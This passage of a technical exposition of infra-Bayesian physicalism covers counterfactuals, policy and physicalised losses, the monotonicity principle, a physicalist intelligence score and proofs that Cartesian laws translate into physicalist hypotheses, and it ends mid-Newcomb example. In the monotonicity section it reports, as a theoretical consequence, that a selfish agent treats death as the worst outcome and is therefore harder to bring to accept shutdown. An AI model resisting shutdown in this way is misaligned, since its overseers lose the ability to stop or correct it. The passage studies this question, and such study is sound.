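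This makes the problem learnable, but it doesn't improve the outcome in the second world. The loss there was avoidable under the naive counterfactual, whereas under the fair one it counts as outside the agent's control. If the second world is much more probable than the first, P will in fact run more often for an agent that goes right after two red flashes. A fair agent gives up that gain so that it can rely on its memory.

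The protection is also limited, because the first condition checks the actions recorded in h but not the last observation, which no later action depends on yet. If the light flashed only once, the forged memory would be "I waited and saw red", and the only earlier run to check would be on the empty history, which the second world contains. The forged memory would then count as lived, and both policies would return to their naive losses. If a simulator departs from the agent's real life only at the last moment, this definition treats the agent as having two copies that see different things.

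### How well supported the definition is

Kosoy and Appel call the fair version tentative, and in 2021 their one result in its favour was that C_fair(π) depends only on what π does on histories that an agent following π could reach. To see why, let (y, α) be a pair in C_fair(π), h a history in H(y, α), and g any earlier history within h. Since g also belongs to H(y, α), G_y(g) = π(g). Because y is a member of α, the first condition implies that G_y(g) is also the action that h records after g. Every action in h is therefore one that π would take, so an agent following π could reach h. If another policy π′ agrees with π on all histories that π could reach, it agrees with π on h. Since this holds for every h in H(y, α), (y, α) also belongs to C_fair(π′). The converse holds by the same argument.

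The naive version doesn't have this property, because it can assign different losses to two policies that differ only in how they would react to a memory of something neither would ever do. The result shows that the fair definition is coherent, but it doesn't show whether agents that use it can learn.

Applications of the theory haven't settled which counterfactual to use either. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which models an agent and its environment as one quantum system, uses naive counterfactuals because they are simpler. The choice changes the expected losses, but all the paper's theorems hold under both versions. Kosoy and Appel expected regret bounds to provide the real test. Kosoy's later proposal for an agent with three modules uses a counterfactual that differs from both.

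### The policy loss

To score a policy, the agent transforms its hypotheses Θ_i and averages them with its prior weights ζ(i) as before, and then applies the fair counterfactual (pr drops the physical states):

L_pol(π) = max of θ(L) over all θ in Σ ζ(i) pr Br(Θ_i) with supp θ ⊆ C_fair(π).

The lamp example from the first section also applies here if its single program is the agent, which takes one action, 0 or 1. The agent's loss is 0 if the universe runs its program and the output is 0, and 1 otherwise. The only history is the empty one, which meets the first condition because it records no actions. Supposing that the agent takes action 0 therefore keeps the pairs (0, {0}) and (0, {0, 1}).

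When the lamp lights with probability 0.1 after action 0 and 0.8 after action 1, the worst contribution is the one found earlier, which puts 0.3 on the program being unrealised and 0.7 on its being realised with output 0. The policy loss of action 0 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. For action 1 it is 1, since the agent loses 1 whether or not its program runs. The other two lamps give the following:

| Distance t between the lamp's two distributions | Policy loss of action 0 | Policy loss of action 1 | Difference |
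|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column equals t. A hypothesis on which the universe might not run the agent at all adds the same amount to the loss under every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. Kosoy and Appel count this as an advantage over Cartesian agents, which assume that they exist. A theory that explains why the agent exists, as evolution does for humans, gains influence over a physicalist agent's decisions. A hypothesis with so many copies of the agent that every possible history occurs somewhere typically loses influence, because the same things happen whatever the agent does.

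With several hypotheses, the policy loss is the prior-weighted average of the losses under each one. A mixture puts all its weight on C_fair(π) only if each of its parts does, so the agent can find the worst case for each hypothesis separately. An agent that gives equal probability to the second and third lamps has a policy loss of ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15 for action 0. The Cartesian agent averages over laws in the same way.

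### A loss on experiences

The theory allows a wide range of loss functions on elΓ, but someone who starts with a Cartesian agent has a loss L(d) on destinies. Definition 3.1 translates it. The experienced histories of a pair (y, α) are the histories in H(y, α), each extended by the agent's next action, provided that all members of α agree on that action. The physicalised loss is

L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories ha of max over destinies d that continue ha of L(d).

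The agent completes each experienced history in the worst possible way and then takes the best of the results. Consider a life of three turns in which each action costs 0 or 1, so that L is between 0 and 3. A single copy lives all three turns and pays 1, 0 and 0. After its first action, the worst completion costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. After the second it costs 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and after the third nothing is left open and the loss is 1. The minimum is 1, which is the ordinary Cartesian loss of this life. Other cases come out as follows:

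| What the universe runs | Calculation | Physicalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| One copy that pays 1, 0, 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 |
| One copy that pays 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| Both of these copies | min(1, 3) | 1 |
| One copy that pays 1, 0 and then dies | 1 + 0 + 1 | 2 |

With two copies, only the one with the lower loss counts. The copy that dies early has the same loss as one that survives to the worst possible third turn. A copy "dies" when nothing in the universe depends any longer on what the program would do next. If the universe doesn't run even the first turn, there are no experienced histories and the formula is undefined. The natural convention is then to use the largest loss of any destiny, which also fits the lamp example.

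A physicalist agent scores a policy by its best copy rather than by an average over possible outcomes. If a fair coin decides whether a single agent's loss is 0 or 3, its expected loss is 1.5. If the universe runs the agent on both outcomes, its physicalised loss is 0. This matters in quantum mechanics, where a physicalist hypothesis can contain several branches at once. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample to the claim that a policy's physicalist loss equals its expected loss under the Copenhagen interpretation, in which only one outcome of a measurement occurs. The gap between the two losses can grow in proportion to time, because one early step may decide everything that follows. The two losses are related asymptotically if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

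The same min–max pattern works for agents that care about something other than themselves. Kosoy and Appel's example is an agent that wants gliders (small travelling patterns) in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The definition replaces experienced histories with finite regions of the grid's space and time that include everything in the past that their cells depend on. A region counts if the universe runs the computations that link its cells. The agent again scores each region by its worst completion and takes the best score. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent values a simulated object as much as a real one, since it doesn't matter what carries out the computations.

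### The monotonicity principle

Definition 3.1 is one choice among many, and Kosoy and Appel say it is somewhat arbitrary. They don't think the same of a property it shares with every loss function that the 2021 theory can really use. This is the monotonicity principle:

if α ⊆ α′, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′).

In other words, running more computations can never increase the loss.

The principle comes from the bridge transform, which can never rule out that a program runs. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it wanted some program not to run, it would always have to assume that the program did. To state this formally, for any loss f, let f_max(y, α) be the largest value of f(y, β) over all subsets β of α that contain y. By Proposition 3.1 of the article, f and f_max have the same worst-case expectation under every ultracontribution that the bridge transform can produce. Suppose the agent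 controls the lamp and loses 1 if the universe runs its program with output 0, and nothing if the program does not run. Then f(0, {0}) = 1 and f(0, {0, 1}) = 0, but f_max is 1 in both cases, so the agent's preference that its program not run has no effect on what it does.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome (for a fixed y), and an extra copy can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a causally separate world is never bad, no matter what happens in it. This theory can't represent the preferences of the many people who think that some lives and some worlds are worse than none.

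Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory doesn't describe them. The second is that the formalism may be wrong. They mention a simple repair, which keeps only the largest sets α that the bridge transform allows, but it breaks the rule that a more detailed hypothesis should lead to more definite conclusions about which computations run. The third is that every death is the agent's first, so the agent can never be certain what follows it, and a preference for death over misery might really be a belief in some kind of afterlife. The fourth is to accept the principle.

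The third response preserves the behaviour but changes the explanation, since a person who would rather die than suffer usually doesn't mean that they expect something pleasant afterwards. The second response has been the most productive, since *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops a version of it that removes the restriction to the best-off copy.

### Physicalist intelligence

The policy loss compares policies for a fixed program G. But a real agent's policy is whatever its program computes, so Kosoy and Appel also wanted a score for programs. Let G* be the policy that G actually follows, and let ξ be a probability distribution over policies that serves as a baseline. The physicalist intelligence of G (Definition 1.6) is

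g(G) = −log Pr over π drawn from ξ of [L_pol(π) ≤ L_pol(G*)].

The score is minus the logarithm of the share of baseline policies that do at least as well as the agent. It is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Suppose an agent may face ten different histories with two possible actions on each, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and the baseline gives each the same probability. If the agent follows the single best policy, the share is 1 in 1,024 and the score is 10 bits. If half of the policies do at least as well as the agent, the score is 1 bit, and if all of them do, it is 0.

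A perfect agent would need an infinite score, and so a share of zero. But the share always includes the agent's own policy. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies and gives every computable policy a positive probability. If the shortest description of G* takes k bits, the baseline gives G* a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, so g(G) can't be much more than k.

AIXI, the well-known ideal Cartesian agent, combines Solomonoff's prior with perfect planning and is uncomputable. The physicalist theory has no counterpart, because an uncomputable agent has no source code and g is therefore undefined for it. Kosoy and Appel considered extending the definition to agents that may use a different program for each input length, but this leads to a circularity. L_pol depends on the agent's code, both because a selfish loss depends on runs of that code and because C_fair(π) restricts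 what the code does. Rewriting the program to follow the best policy changes the code, which may change which policy is best, so it isn't obvious that any such agent is optimal by its own standard.

An ordinary program can avoid the circle by searching for a policy whose loss is within some small ε of the minimum. It can do this by quining, a standard technique that lets a program obtain its own source code. Kosoy and Appel expected such programs to reach arbitrarily high finite scores in a version of the theory with an infinite time horizon, but left the proof to future work.

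Intelligence in this sense is a rank, while regret is an amount of loss, so an agent can have low regret and low intelligence, or high regret and high intelligence. Suppose that one of the 1,024 policies has a loss of 0 and all the others have a loss of 0.01. An agent with one of the others has a regret of only 0.01, but its intelligence is 0 bits because every policy does at least as well. Suppose instead that the best policy has a loss of 0, the second-best 0.9 and all the rest 1. An agent with the second-best policy then has a regret of 0.9 and an intelligence of 9 bits.

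Regret compares the agent with one that knows the true hypothesis, while intelligence compares its policy with others under the same prior. In the two-world trap of the previous section, a policy that does best on average over the prior gets the highest possible intelligence, even though the agent has learned nothing. A high intelligence score therefore does not guarantee that the agent will eventually do well in the world it is in.

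The formula for regret carries over easily. For a single hypothesis Θ, the regret of π could be its policy loss minus the smallest policy loss that any policy achieves. It is harder to show that some interesting class of hypotheses is learnable in this sense. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 article contained no loss bounds, but that its ideas should yield some simple ones. If an agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in without incurring any loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a computation that it can run without loss. The flashing light is such an experiment, and the bound holds there under the fair counterfactual but not under the naive one. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still listed a definition of physicalist regret that permits learning, together with bounds on it, as the most important work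 left to do.

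## Translating a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one

Kosoy and Appel proved one kind of result about losses, but it concerns single hypotheses, not learning. Suppose an agent has a boundary, so that a causal law W describes its world completely. A physicalist agent can then hold a hypothesis built from W under which every policy has the same loss as in the Cartesian theory. They regard this as a sanity test, since a theory that doesn't assume a boundary should still give the right answers when there is one. The numbered definitions and results below are theirs. The worked example is invented, and the calculations and remarks introduced with "it follows" are deduced from their definitions.

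In the example, an agent acts, makes an observation and acts again. Each action is 0 or 1, and the observation is good or bad. After action 0, the probability of a bad observation is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent knows nothing more about it. After action 1, the probability is exactly 0.3. The loss is 1 if the observation is bad and 0 otherwise, regardless of the second action.

In the Cartesian calculation, the worst-case loss is 0.4 for a policy that starts with 0 and 0.3 for a policy that starts with 1, so the agent should start with 1.

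### Building the hypothesis

The only programs in the translated hypothesis are the agent's own responses to histories. There is no computer, or only one that can run just the agent's program. A computational universe therefore assigns an action to every history, which is what a policy does, so Γ is the set of policies. The physical states are the destinies, so Φ = D, and each state contains only the complete record of what the agent did and saw.

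The example has five histories: the empty one and one for each combination of a first action and an observation. A policy chooses one of two actions at each history, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 destinies.

The hypothesis itself combines complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy with the law:

Θ_W = ⊤_Γ ⋉ W.

Here ⊤_Γ is the set of all contributions on Γ. The symbol ⋉ means that each member of Θ_W is built by freely choosing a weighting of the policies and, for each policy π, a member of W(π). Each W(π) here includes the smaller contributions below its probability distributions. The weight of the pair (π, d) is the weight of π times the probability of d under the chosen member of W(π).

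For instance, one member of Θ_W puts weight ½ on each of two policies, always playing 0 and always playing 1, and sets the unknown probability to 0.4. It gives the destiny "0, bad, 0" a weight of ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 and "0, good, 0" a weight of 0.3. The destinies "1, bad, 1" and "1, good, 1" get 0.15 and 0.35. Another member puts all its weight on a single policy. The agent needs all of these members for the reasons given in the first section.

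### One measure for all policies

An environment gives a separate distribution over destinies for each policy. The proofs use a more compact description, which gives each destiny d a weight ϖ(d). This weight is the product of the probabilities of the observations in d, each conditional on everything that came before it. The product has no factors for the actions, so ϖ(d) is the probability that d happens if the agent takes the actions in d.

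Let p be the probability of a bad observation after action 0. Since the last action has no influence, the eight destinies form four pairs:

| Destinies | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| 0, bad, then 0 or 1 | p |
| 0, good, then 0 or 1 | 1 − p |
| 1, bad, then 0 or 1 | 0.3 |
| 1, good, then 0 or 1 | 0.7 |

The eight weights add up to 4, so ϖ is not a probability distribution. But each policy can produce only two of the destinies, one for each observation, and the weights of those two always add up to 1. Keeping the weights of the destinies a policy can produce and setting the others to 0 gives the distribution for that policy.

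Kosoy and Appel define this for any relation Q between two finite sets Y and X, where Q(y) is the set of all x related to y. A polycontribution (Definition 4.1) is a function ϖ that gives each x a non-negative weight, such that the weights in Q(y) add up to at most 1 for every y. If they always add up to exactly 1, ϖ is a polydistribution. A polycontribution kernel (Definition 4.2) sends each y to the part of ϖ that lies in Q(y):

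κ(y; x) = ϖ(x) if x is in Q(y), and 0 otherwise.

For an agent, Y is the set of policies and X is the set of destinies. The relation Q₀ pairs each policy with the destinies it can produce.

Every environment is a polycontribution kernel over Q₀. The converse also holds if the kernel gives every policy a full probability distribution, and the example shows why. Two policies both start with 0 and react in the same way to a good observation, but after a bad one, the first plays 0 and the second plays 1. Each policy's weights add up to 1, and the two policies share the destiny with the good observation, so "0, bad, 0" and "0, bad, 1" must have the same weight. The last action therefore can't affect the probability of the observation before it. The rule that causes come before their effects follows from using the same weights for every policy, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

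A law assigns a set of distributions to each policy, so Kosoy and Appel also need a set-valued version of the polycontribution kernel. They build this polyultracontribution kernel (Definition 4.3) from a family of polycontribution kernels. Its value at y contains the family's values at y, along with all their mixtures and limits. A causal law is built from a set of environments in the same way, so it is a polyultracontribution kernel over Q₀. In the example, the family has one kernel for each p between 0.2 and 0.4, but the kernels for 0.2 and 0.4 would be enough because their mixtures give the rest.

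Some laws have no such description. Suppose the chance of a bad observation depended on what the agent would have done after a good one, as it might if a predictor were involved. Two policies could then produce "0, bad, 0" with different probabilities, so no single weight for that destiny would fit both.

### Which computations the universe runs

Proposition 4.1 gives the bridge transform of any hypothesis built in this way. If Ξ is a polyultracontribution kernel over Q and Θ = ⊤_Γ ⋉ Ξ, then

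Br(Θ) = [⊤_Γ ⋉ (Q⁻¹ ⋊ Ξ)]↓.

Q⁻¹(d) is the set of policies that can produce d. To build the right-hand side, we attach the set α = Q⁻¹(d) to every pair (π, d) for each member of the hypothesis. The arrow then adds all contributions with smaller sets α, in which the universe runs more computations. As before, the transform can't rule these out.

For example, the policies that can produce the destiny "0, bad, 1" all start with 0 and respond to "0, bad" with 1. Their responses to the other three histories are free, which gives 2³ = 8 policies. Since these policies all agree only on the two responses that occur in the destiny, the universe runs the agent's program on the empty history and on "0, bad", and need not run it on any other history. The same holds for the other seven destinies. Together, the eight sets contain 64 policies, counting repeats, because each of the 32 policies belongs to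 two sets, one for each observation it might receive.

The realised computations are therefore exactly the agent's responses along the destiny that occurs. A Cartesian agent assumes that it lives through only one sequence of events, whereas here the bridge transform derives this from a hypothesis that does not specify which histories are real.

Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of the two companion pieces with proofs, establishes the proposition with a circle of three inequalities. It is enough to compare the two sides on loss functions that never decrease when α grows, because both sides are closed under shrinking α. For such a loss function:

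1. The expected loss under Br(Θ) is at most what it would be if α were always the set of policies under which the hypothesis allows d. This is a general property of the bridge transform (Proposition 2.7), since substituting any other policy would lead to something the hypothesis forbids.
2. Any policy under which the hypothesis allows d can produce d. Replacing α by Q⁻¹(d) therefore makes it larger or leaves it unchanged, and the expected loss can't fall.
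3. The expected loss with α = Q⁻¹(d) is at most the expected loss under Br(Θ), because some contribution in Br(Θ) achieves it. To build this contribution, take the policy and the environment that together give the highest loss, and attach Q⁻¹(d) to each destiny.

The circle is complete, so all the expected losses are equal. The third step takes the most work, because the new contribution has to pass the substitution test in the definition of the bridge transform. Suppose the chosen policy always plays 0 and the chosen environment has p = 0.4. The contribution then puts 0.4 on "0, bad, 0" and 0.6 on "0, good, 0". The test replaces the policy with another one and deletes every destiny that the new policy can't produce:

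| New policy | Number of such policies | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with 0, then plays 0 after either observation | 4 | 1 |
| Starts with 0, then plays 1 after bad and 0 after good | 4 | 0.6 |
| Starts with 0, then plays 0 after bad and 1 after good | 4 | 0.4 |
| Starts with 0, then plays 1 after either observation | 4 | 0 |
| Starts with 1 | 16 | 0 |

In the second row, "0, good, 0" has weight 0.6. The law allows this because the new policy also produces that destiny with probability 0.6 in the same environment. The same reasoning works in every row. Any destiny d that survives the deletion has weight ϖ(d), which doesn't depend on the policy, so its weight never exceeds its probability under the new policy in that environment.

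### Why the losses agree

The second result, Corollary 4.3, compares the losses. Let L be a Cartesian loss on destinies and L_phys its physicalised version, which completes each experienced history in the worst way and takes the best result. Let C_fair(π) be the pairs that are compatible with π under the fair counterfactual. Suppose also that every destiny the law allows under a policy is consistent with that policy in the sense of the agent's computer. Then, for every policy π,

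max of θ(L_phys) over all θ in pr Br(Θ_W) with supp θ ⊆ C_fair(π) = max of θ(L) over all θ in W(π).

The left-hand side is the policy loss from the previous section and the right-hand side is the Cartesian expected loss. Kosoy's proof has four main steps:

1. Replace the supposition with a change to the loss. Keeping only contributions supported on C_fair(π) has the same effect as keeping all of them and setting the loss to 0 outside C_fair(π), because an ultracontribution also contains whatever is left of a member after some of its weight is deleted.
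2. Find the worst α. If α grows, its members agree on fewer past actions, so fewer histories count as lived, and the supposition becomes easier to satisfy. The minimum in L_phys also runs over fewer experienced histories. Neither change can lower the loss, so the worst case has the largest α, which is Q₀⁻¹(d) by Proposition 4.1.
3. Compute L_phys for this α. The experienced histories are exactly the initial segments of d that end in an action. If a history departs from d in an action, it fails because every policy in α takes the action in d. If it departs in an observation, it fails because α contains policies that respond to it differently. The longest segment is d itself, which leaves nothing open, and no shorter segment has a better worst completion. Hence L_phys = L(d).
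4. Compare with W(π) from both sides. The agent's program may simply follow π, which already gives the full Cartesian loss. To see that nothing gives more, suppose the program follows another policy π′ that satisfies the supposition when d occurs. Then π can produce d too, and each environment gives d the same weight under both policies. The destinies that count therefore never weigh more than they would under π.

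In the example, suppose the agent always plays 0. If the observation is bad, the experienced histories are "0" and "0, bad, 0". The worst completion of "0" has a loss of 1, and the complete destiny "0, bad, 0" also has a loss of 1, so the physicalised loss is 1. If the observation is good, the worst completion of "0" still has a loss of 1, but "0, good, 0" has a loss of 0, so the physicalised loss is 0. The worst environment gives the bad observation a probability of 0.4, so the policy's loss is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If the agent always plays 1, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. All 16 policies that start with 0 have a loss of 0.4, and all 16 that start with 1 have a loss of 0.3, as in the Cartesian theory.

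The example also shows why the second step is needed. Br(Θ_W) contains contributions in which α is a single policy, so the universe runs the agent's program on every history. The agent then experiences both the good and the bad observation, and its physicalised loss is 0. These contributions are never the worst case, so they don't affect the worst-case loss.

### Does the result favour the fair counterfactual?

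Under the fair counterfactual, the program must match the supposed policy only on histories that count as lived. When "0, bad, 0" occurs, these are the empty history, "0, bad" and "0, good". The last is included because the definition doesn't check a history's final observation. Matching on these three histories leaves 4 of the 32 policies, while the naive counterfactual requires a match on all five and leaves only one.

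Corollary 4.3 also holds under the naive counterfactual. Every pair that satisfies the naive condition also satisfies the fair one, so the naive loss can't be higher. It can't be lower either, since the contribution in which the program follows π satisfies both conditions. The fair version was designed to handle forged memories, which causal laws don't contain. So the corollary is no evidence for preferring one counterfactual to the other, and the case for the fair version still depends on the arguments about learning in the previous section.

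### The assumptions

The proof relies mainly on causality, which it uses in the substitution test and again when it compares π with π′. Both steps depend on a destiny having the same weight under every policy that can produce it.

The third step uses the assumption about the computer. Without it, the law could allow the computer to misreport what the agent's program does, and parts of the agent's real life might then not count as lived. Together with causality, the assumption also prevents the agent from using the computer to simulate itself on any history it hasn't lived through. The result of such a simulation would have to match what the policy does on that history, so the probability of an observation would depend on a response outside the destiny.

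All the sets are finite, including the time horizon. Kosoy and Appel call the finite horizon a simplification and report progress on infinite spaces. Kosoy proves that the bridge transform is continuous when all the sets are finite, so a small change in the hypothesis has a small effect on the result. Kosoy and Appel expect only a weaker form of continuity to hold in infinite spaces. For example, a pointer might stand at position 0 if a program outputs 0 and at position 1/n if it outputs 1. For every n, the two positions differ and the universe certainly runs the program, but in the limit the positions coincide and the program may be unrealised with probability 1.

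The sets become enormous even with a finite horizon. With two actions and two observations, an agent that acts ten times has 349,525 possible histories and 2^349,525 policies. The translation is useful for proving things about agents, but no agent could carry it out by listing the policies.

The proof also requires the agent to have at least two actions, an assumption Kosoy and Appel don't list. The third step uses two policies that respond differently to an observation that didn't occur. If the last action in the example were forced, no such policies would exist. The agent's response to both observations would be known in advance and would count as realised, just as 2 + 2 = 4 does for an agent that is certain of it. The agent would then count as having experienced the good observation whatever its policy, so every policy would have a physicalised loss of 0. This is why the example includes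 a last action that seems pointless.

The corollary establishes the equality only for the physicalised loss, not for the many other loss functions on elΓ that a physicalist agent may have.

### What the equality establishes

The corollary is a consistency check on the bridge transform, the supposition of a policy and the physicalised loss. Kosoy and Appel chose these three definitions for separate reasons, and an error in any one could easily have broken the equality. Because the equality holds for every policy, the best policy and the regret of all the others under a single law also stay the same.

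The agreement doesn't depend on the restriction that running more computations can never be worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction. Its conservative bridge transform starts from the contributions in Br(Θ) that can't be moved to larger sets α. The corollary also holds for this transform, with the same physicalised loss. The contribution in which the program follows π in the worst environment has full weight, and its sets α are already as large as possible, so the transform keeps it and the loss can't fall. The transform adds nothing that was not in Br(Θ), so the loss can't rise either.

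The corollary applies to a hypothesis whose physical states contain the agent's one life and nothing else, so it does not imply that every Cartesian agent is really a physicalist agent. Some additions to the physical states make no difference. For example, if the room is warmer after a good observation, the temperature depends on the agent's program only through the destiny, and by Proposition 2.11 it does not affect which computations are realised.

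But suppose that a copy of the agent in the next room always receives the opposite observation, and that the world records the copy's response. The agent's own observations have the same probabilities as before, so a Cartesian agent would still use the law W, which can't express the difference between the two worlds. Proposition 4.1 applies to this world too, with a relation that includes the copy's response. The largest α now fixes three responses instead of two and contains four policies instead of eight. The universe runs the program on both the good and the bad observation. Since the best-off copy determines the physicalised loss, every policy has a loss of 0, and the agent no longer has any reason to prefer action 1.

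The two kinds of agent also have different priors. Corollary 4.3 applies to a given hypothesis and doesn't cover its prior probability. Kosoy and Appel argue informally that the difference in priors can be large if both agents favour hypotheses with short descriptions. The computations in Θ_W are runs of the agent's own program, so a description of Θ_W has to include that program's source code. If the code adds k bits to the description, the prior weight falls by a factor of about 2ᵏ. A highly intelligent agent can't have very short code, so such a physicalist agent starts out with very little belief in a Cartesian boundary. The same argument applies in reverse, because a Cartesian agent would need its own source code to describe a physicalist hypothesis in terms of actions and observations.

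Kosoy and Appel suggest that the gap might close for selfish agents if the length of a description were measured relative to the agent's source code, so that referring to the code added almost nothing to that length. The definition would be circular, because the agent's code would include the prior. They expect quining to solve this, but they didn't construct such a prior.

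## Adding a computer, and where the translation fails

Corollary 4.3, which equates the Cartesian and physicalist losses, assumes that the agent has no computer, or has one that can run only the agent's own program. This is a serious restriction for a learning agent, because much of what it could learn is the results of other calculations. Kosoy and Appel therefore prove a second equality, Corollary 4.5, for agents that can run other programs too. Both equalities can fail if something in the world runs the agent's program on a history that the agent never reaches.

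The numbered definitions and results again come from Kosoy and Appel, except in the last part, which covers a later reformulation. The safe and the transparent box are invented examples, and the calculations with them follow from the definitions.

### Laws that include beliefs about programs

Suppose an agent wants to open a safe. The code is a single digit, the output of a program that computes the millionth decimal of √2. The agent first runs this program or waits. It then types a digit or walks away, sees whether the safe is open, and ends with an action that has no effect. Its loss is 1 if the safe stays shut, plus 0.1 if it ran the program.

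A computational universe now has two parts, so Γ = Γ₁ × A^H. An element z of Γ₁ gives the outputs of all programs that don't involve the agent. Here z is a single digit. As before, A^H is the set of policies and the physical states are the destinies.

In the previous section, an environment gave each destiny d a weight ϖ(d), the probability that d happens if the agent takes the actions in d. A Turing environment instead gives a weight ϖ(d, z) to each combination of a destiny and a set of program outputs. By Definition 4.4, these weights must satisfy

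Σ over z of [max over π of Σ over d in Q₀(π) of ϖ(d, z)] ≤ 1,

where Q₀(π) is the set of destinies that π can produce. In addition, the weights available to each policy must add up to exactly 1 over all d and z. A policy keeps the weights of the destinies it can produce and sets the others to 0 (Definition 4.5). A Turing law is a set-valued version of this, which Kosoy and Appel build from a family of Turing environments by adding mixtures and limits (Definition 4.6).

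The maximum is taken inside the sum over z, separately for each z, and these largest totals sum to at most 1. Each policy's total over all z is 1, so every policy must reach the largest total for every z. For each z, every policy's weights therefore add up to the same number, which is the probability of z. An agent that considers all ten digits equally likely gives each a probability of 0.1, whatever it plans to do.

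Proposition 4.2 uses this to split a Turing environment into a belief μ about the programs and an ordinary environment for each z. In the physicalist hypothesis, z is then drawn from μ, a policy is chosen freely (possibly a different one for each z), and the environment for that z determines the destiny. If the weights add up to less than 1, the split is not unique, because a constant factor can move from one part to the other. Kosoy and Appel prove that every such split gives the same hypothesis.

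The hypothesis for a Turing law combines the hypotheses of all the Turing environments that fit inside the law (Definition 4.7). This definition is sensible because a mixture of two Turing environments gives a hypothesis already contained in the mixture of their two hypotheses (Proposition 4.3), so it makes no difference whether the family of environments includes the mixtures.

### No entanglement with the agent

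Kosoy and Appel assume that the programs' outputs don't depend on the agent's policy, although the policy may depend on the outputs. They call this the no-entanglement assumption, and it excludes any program that works out what the agent would do.

Suppose Γ₁ included a program that outputs 1 if the agent would type 7 on a certain history, and 0 otherwise. Policies that type 7 there would put a total weight of 1 on output 1, and all others would put a total weight of 1 on output 0. The largest total for each output would then be 1, and their sum, 2, would exceed the limit in Definition 4.4. The same calculation excludes a program that predicts a twin with the same source code.

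Without the assumption, Kosoy and Appel don't expect the two losses to agree. On the physicalist view, an agent that uses its computer to simulate itself should expect to experience those simulations, whereas a Cartesian agent would see only output on a screen.

### Which programs the universe runs

When the only programs were the agent's own responses, the bridge transform could be calculated exactly. With other programs, Proposition 4.4 gives two bounds:

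(Θ ⋉ β₀)↓ ⊆ Br(Θ) ⊆ (Θ ⋉ β₁)↓.

β₀ attaches the set α = {z} × Q₀⁻¹(d) to each point of the hypothesis, and β₁ attaches α = Γ₁ × Q₀⁻¹(d), where Q₀⁻¹(d) contains the policies that can produce d. Under β₀, the universe runs all the other programs, because α fixes all their outputs, while under β₁ it doesn't have to run any of them.

The upper bound follows from the general rule that α can contain only computational universes in which the hypothesis allows d. For the lower bound, Kosoy and Appel show that contributions with α = {z} × Q₀⁻¹(d) pass the substitution test. If a substitution changes z, the result lies outside α and the weight becomes zero. If it changes only the policy, the argument from the causal case applies.

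In the safe example, the true answer depends on what the agent does. Suppose the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the digit, so its Turing law allows every μ:

| What happens | Digits that α can contain |
|---|---|
| The agent runs the program and sees a 5 | Only 5 |
| It waits, types 3, and the safe stays shut | All except 3 |
| It waits and walks away | All ten |

The first row matches β₀, the last matches β₁, and the middle row lies between them. The world depends on whether the digit is 3, but not on which of the other nine digits it is.

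If the agent instead gives each digit a probability of exactly 0.1, then every contribution of full weight has only one digit in α, even when the agent walks away, for the reason given in the first section. So to distinguish programs that run from programs that don't, an agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its computer's answers as well as about its own actions.

### Why the losses still agree

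Corollary 4.5 requires the computer to be reliable. Whenever the law allows a destiny d together with outputs z under a policy π, anything the computer shows in d must match both z and π. Then, for every Cartesian loss L on destinies and every policy π,

max of θ(L_phys) over all θ in pr Br(Θ_W) with supp θ ⊆ C_fair(π) = max of θ(L) over all θ in W(π).

On the right-hand side, L ignores z.

The bounds β₀ and β₁ are far apart, but they give the same expected loss. The physicalised loss uses α only to determine which histories the agent has experienced, and this depends only on the policies in α. Both bounds contain the same policies, Q₀⁻¹(d), and differ only in the outputs of other programs. The bridge transform lies between the bounds, so its expected loss must equal theirs exactly. The rest of the proof is almost the same as for Corollary 4.3.

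An agent that runs the program and types the answer has a loss of 0.1 in both theories. An agent that waits and types 3 has a loss of 0.9 if all digits are equally likely, and 1 if it has complete Knightian uncertainty about the digit. The physicalist agent therefore values its computer exactly as much as the Cartesian agent does.

The argument wouldn't work for an agent that cared about the program itself. If its loss depended on whether anything in the universe computed the millionth decimal of √2, the two bounds would differ.

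### Laws with a predictor

A law with a predictor need not be causal, because the predictor may react to what the agent would have done in a situation that never occurred.

Pseudocausal laws allow some of this. A law W is pseudocausal if, for any two policies π and π′, W(π′) contains every probability distribution in W(π) that puts all its weight on destinies π′ can also produce. What happens can therefore depend on what the agent would do in unlikely situations, but not on what it would do in situations of probability zero.

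Kosoy and Appel remark that the physicalist loss no longer agrees with the Cartesian one for pseudocausal laws. They explain why but give no theorem or worked case. If something simulates a selfish agent in a counterfactual situation, the agent can incur the loss of that situation, because the theory treats the simulation as an experience like any other. It does the same when the agent simulates itself on its own computer.

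A version of Newcomb's problem shows how large the disagreement can be. There are two transparent boxes, and the second always holds 10. A predictor puts 90 in the first box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise it leaves the first box empty. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent looks at the boxes and takes either the first or both, and its loss is 1 minus a hundredth of its gain.

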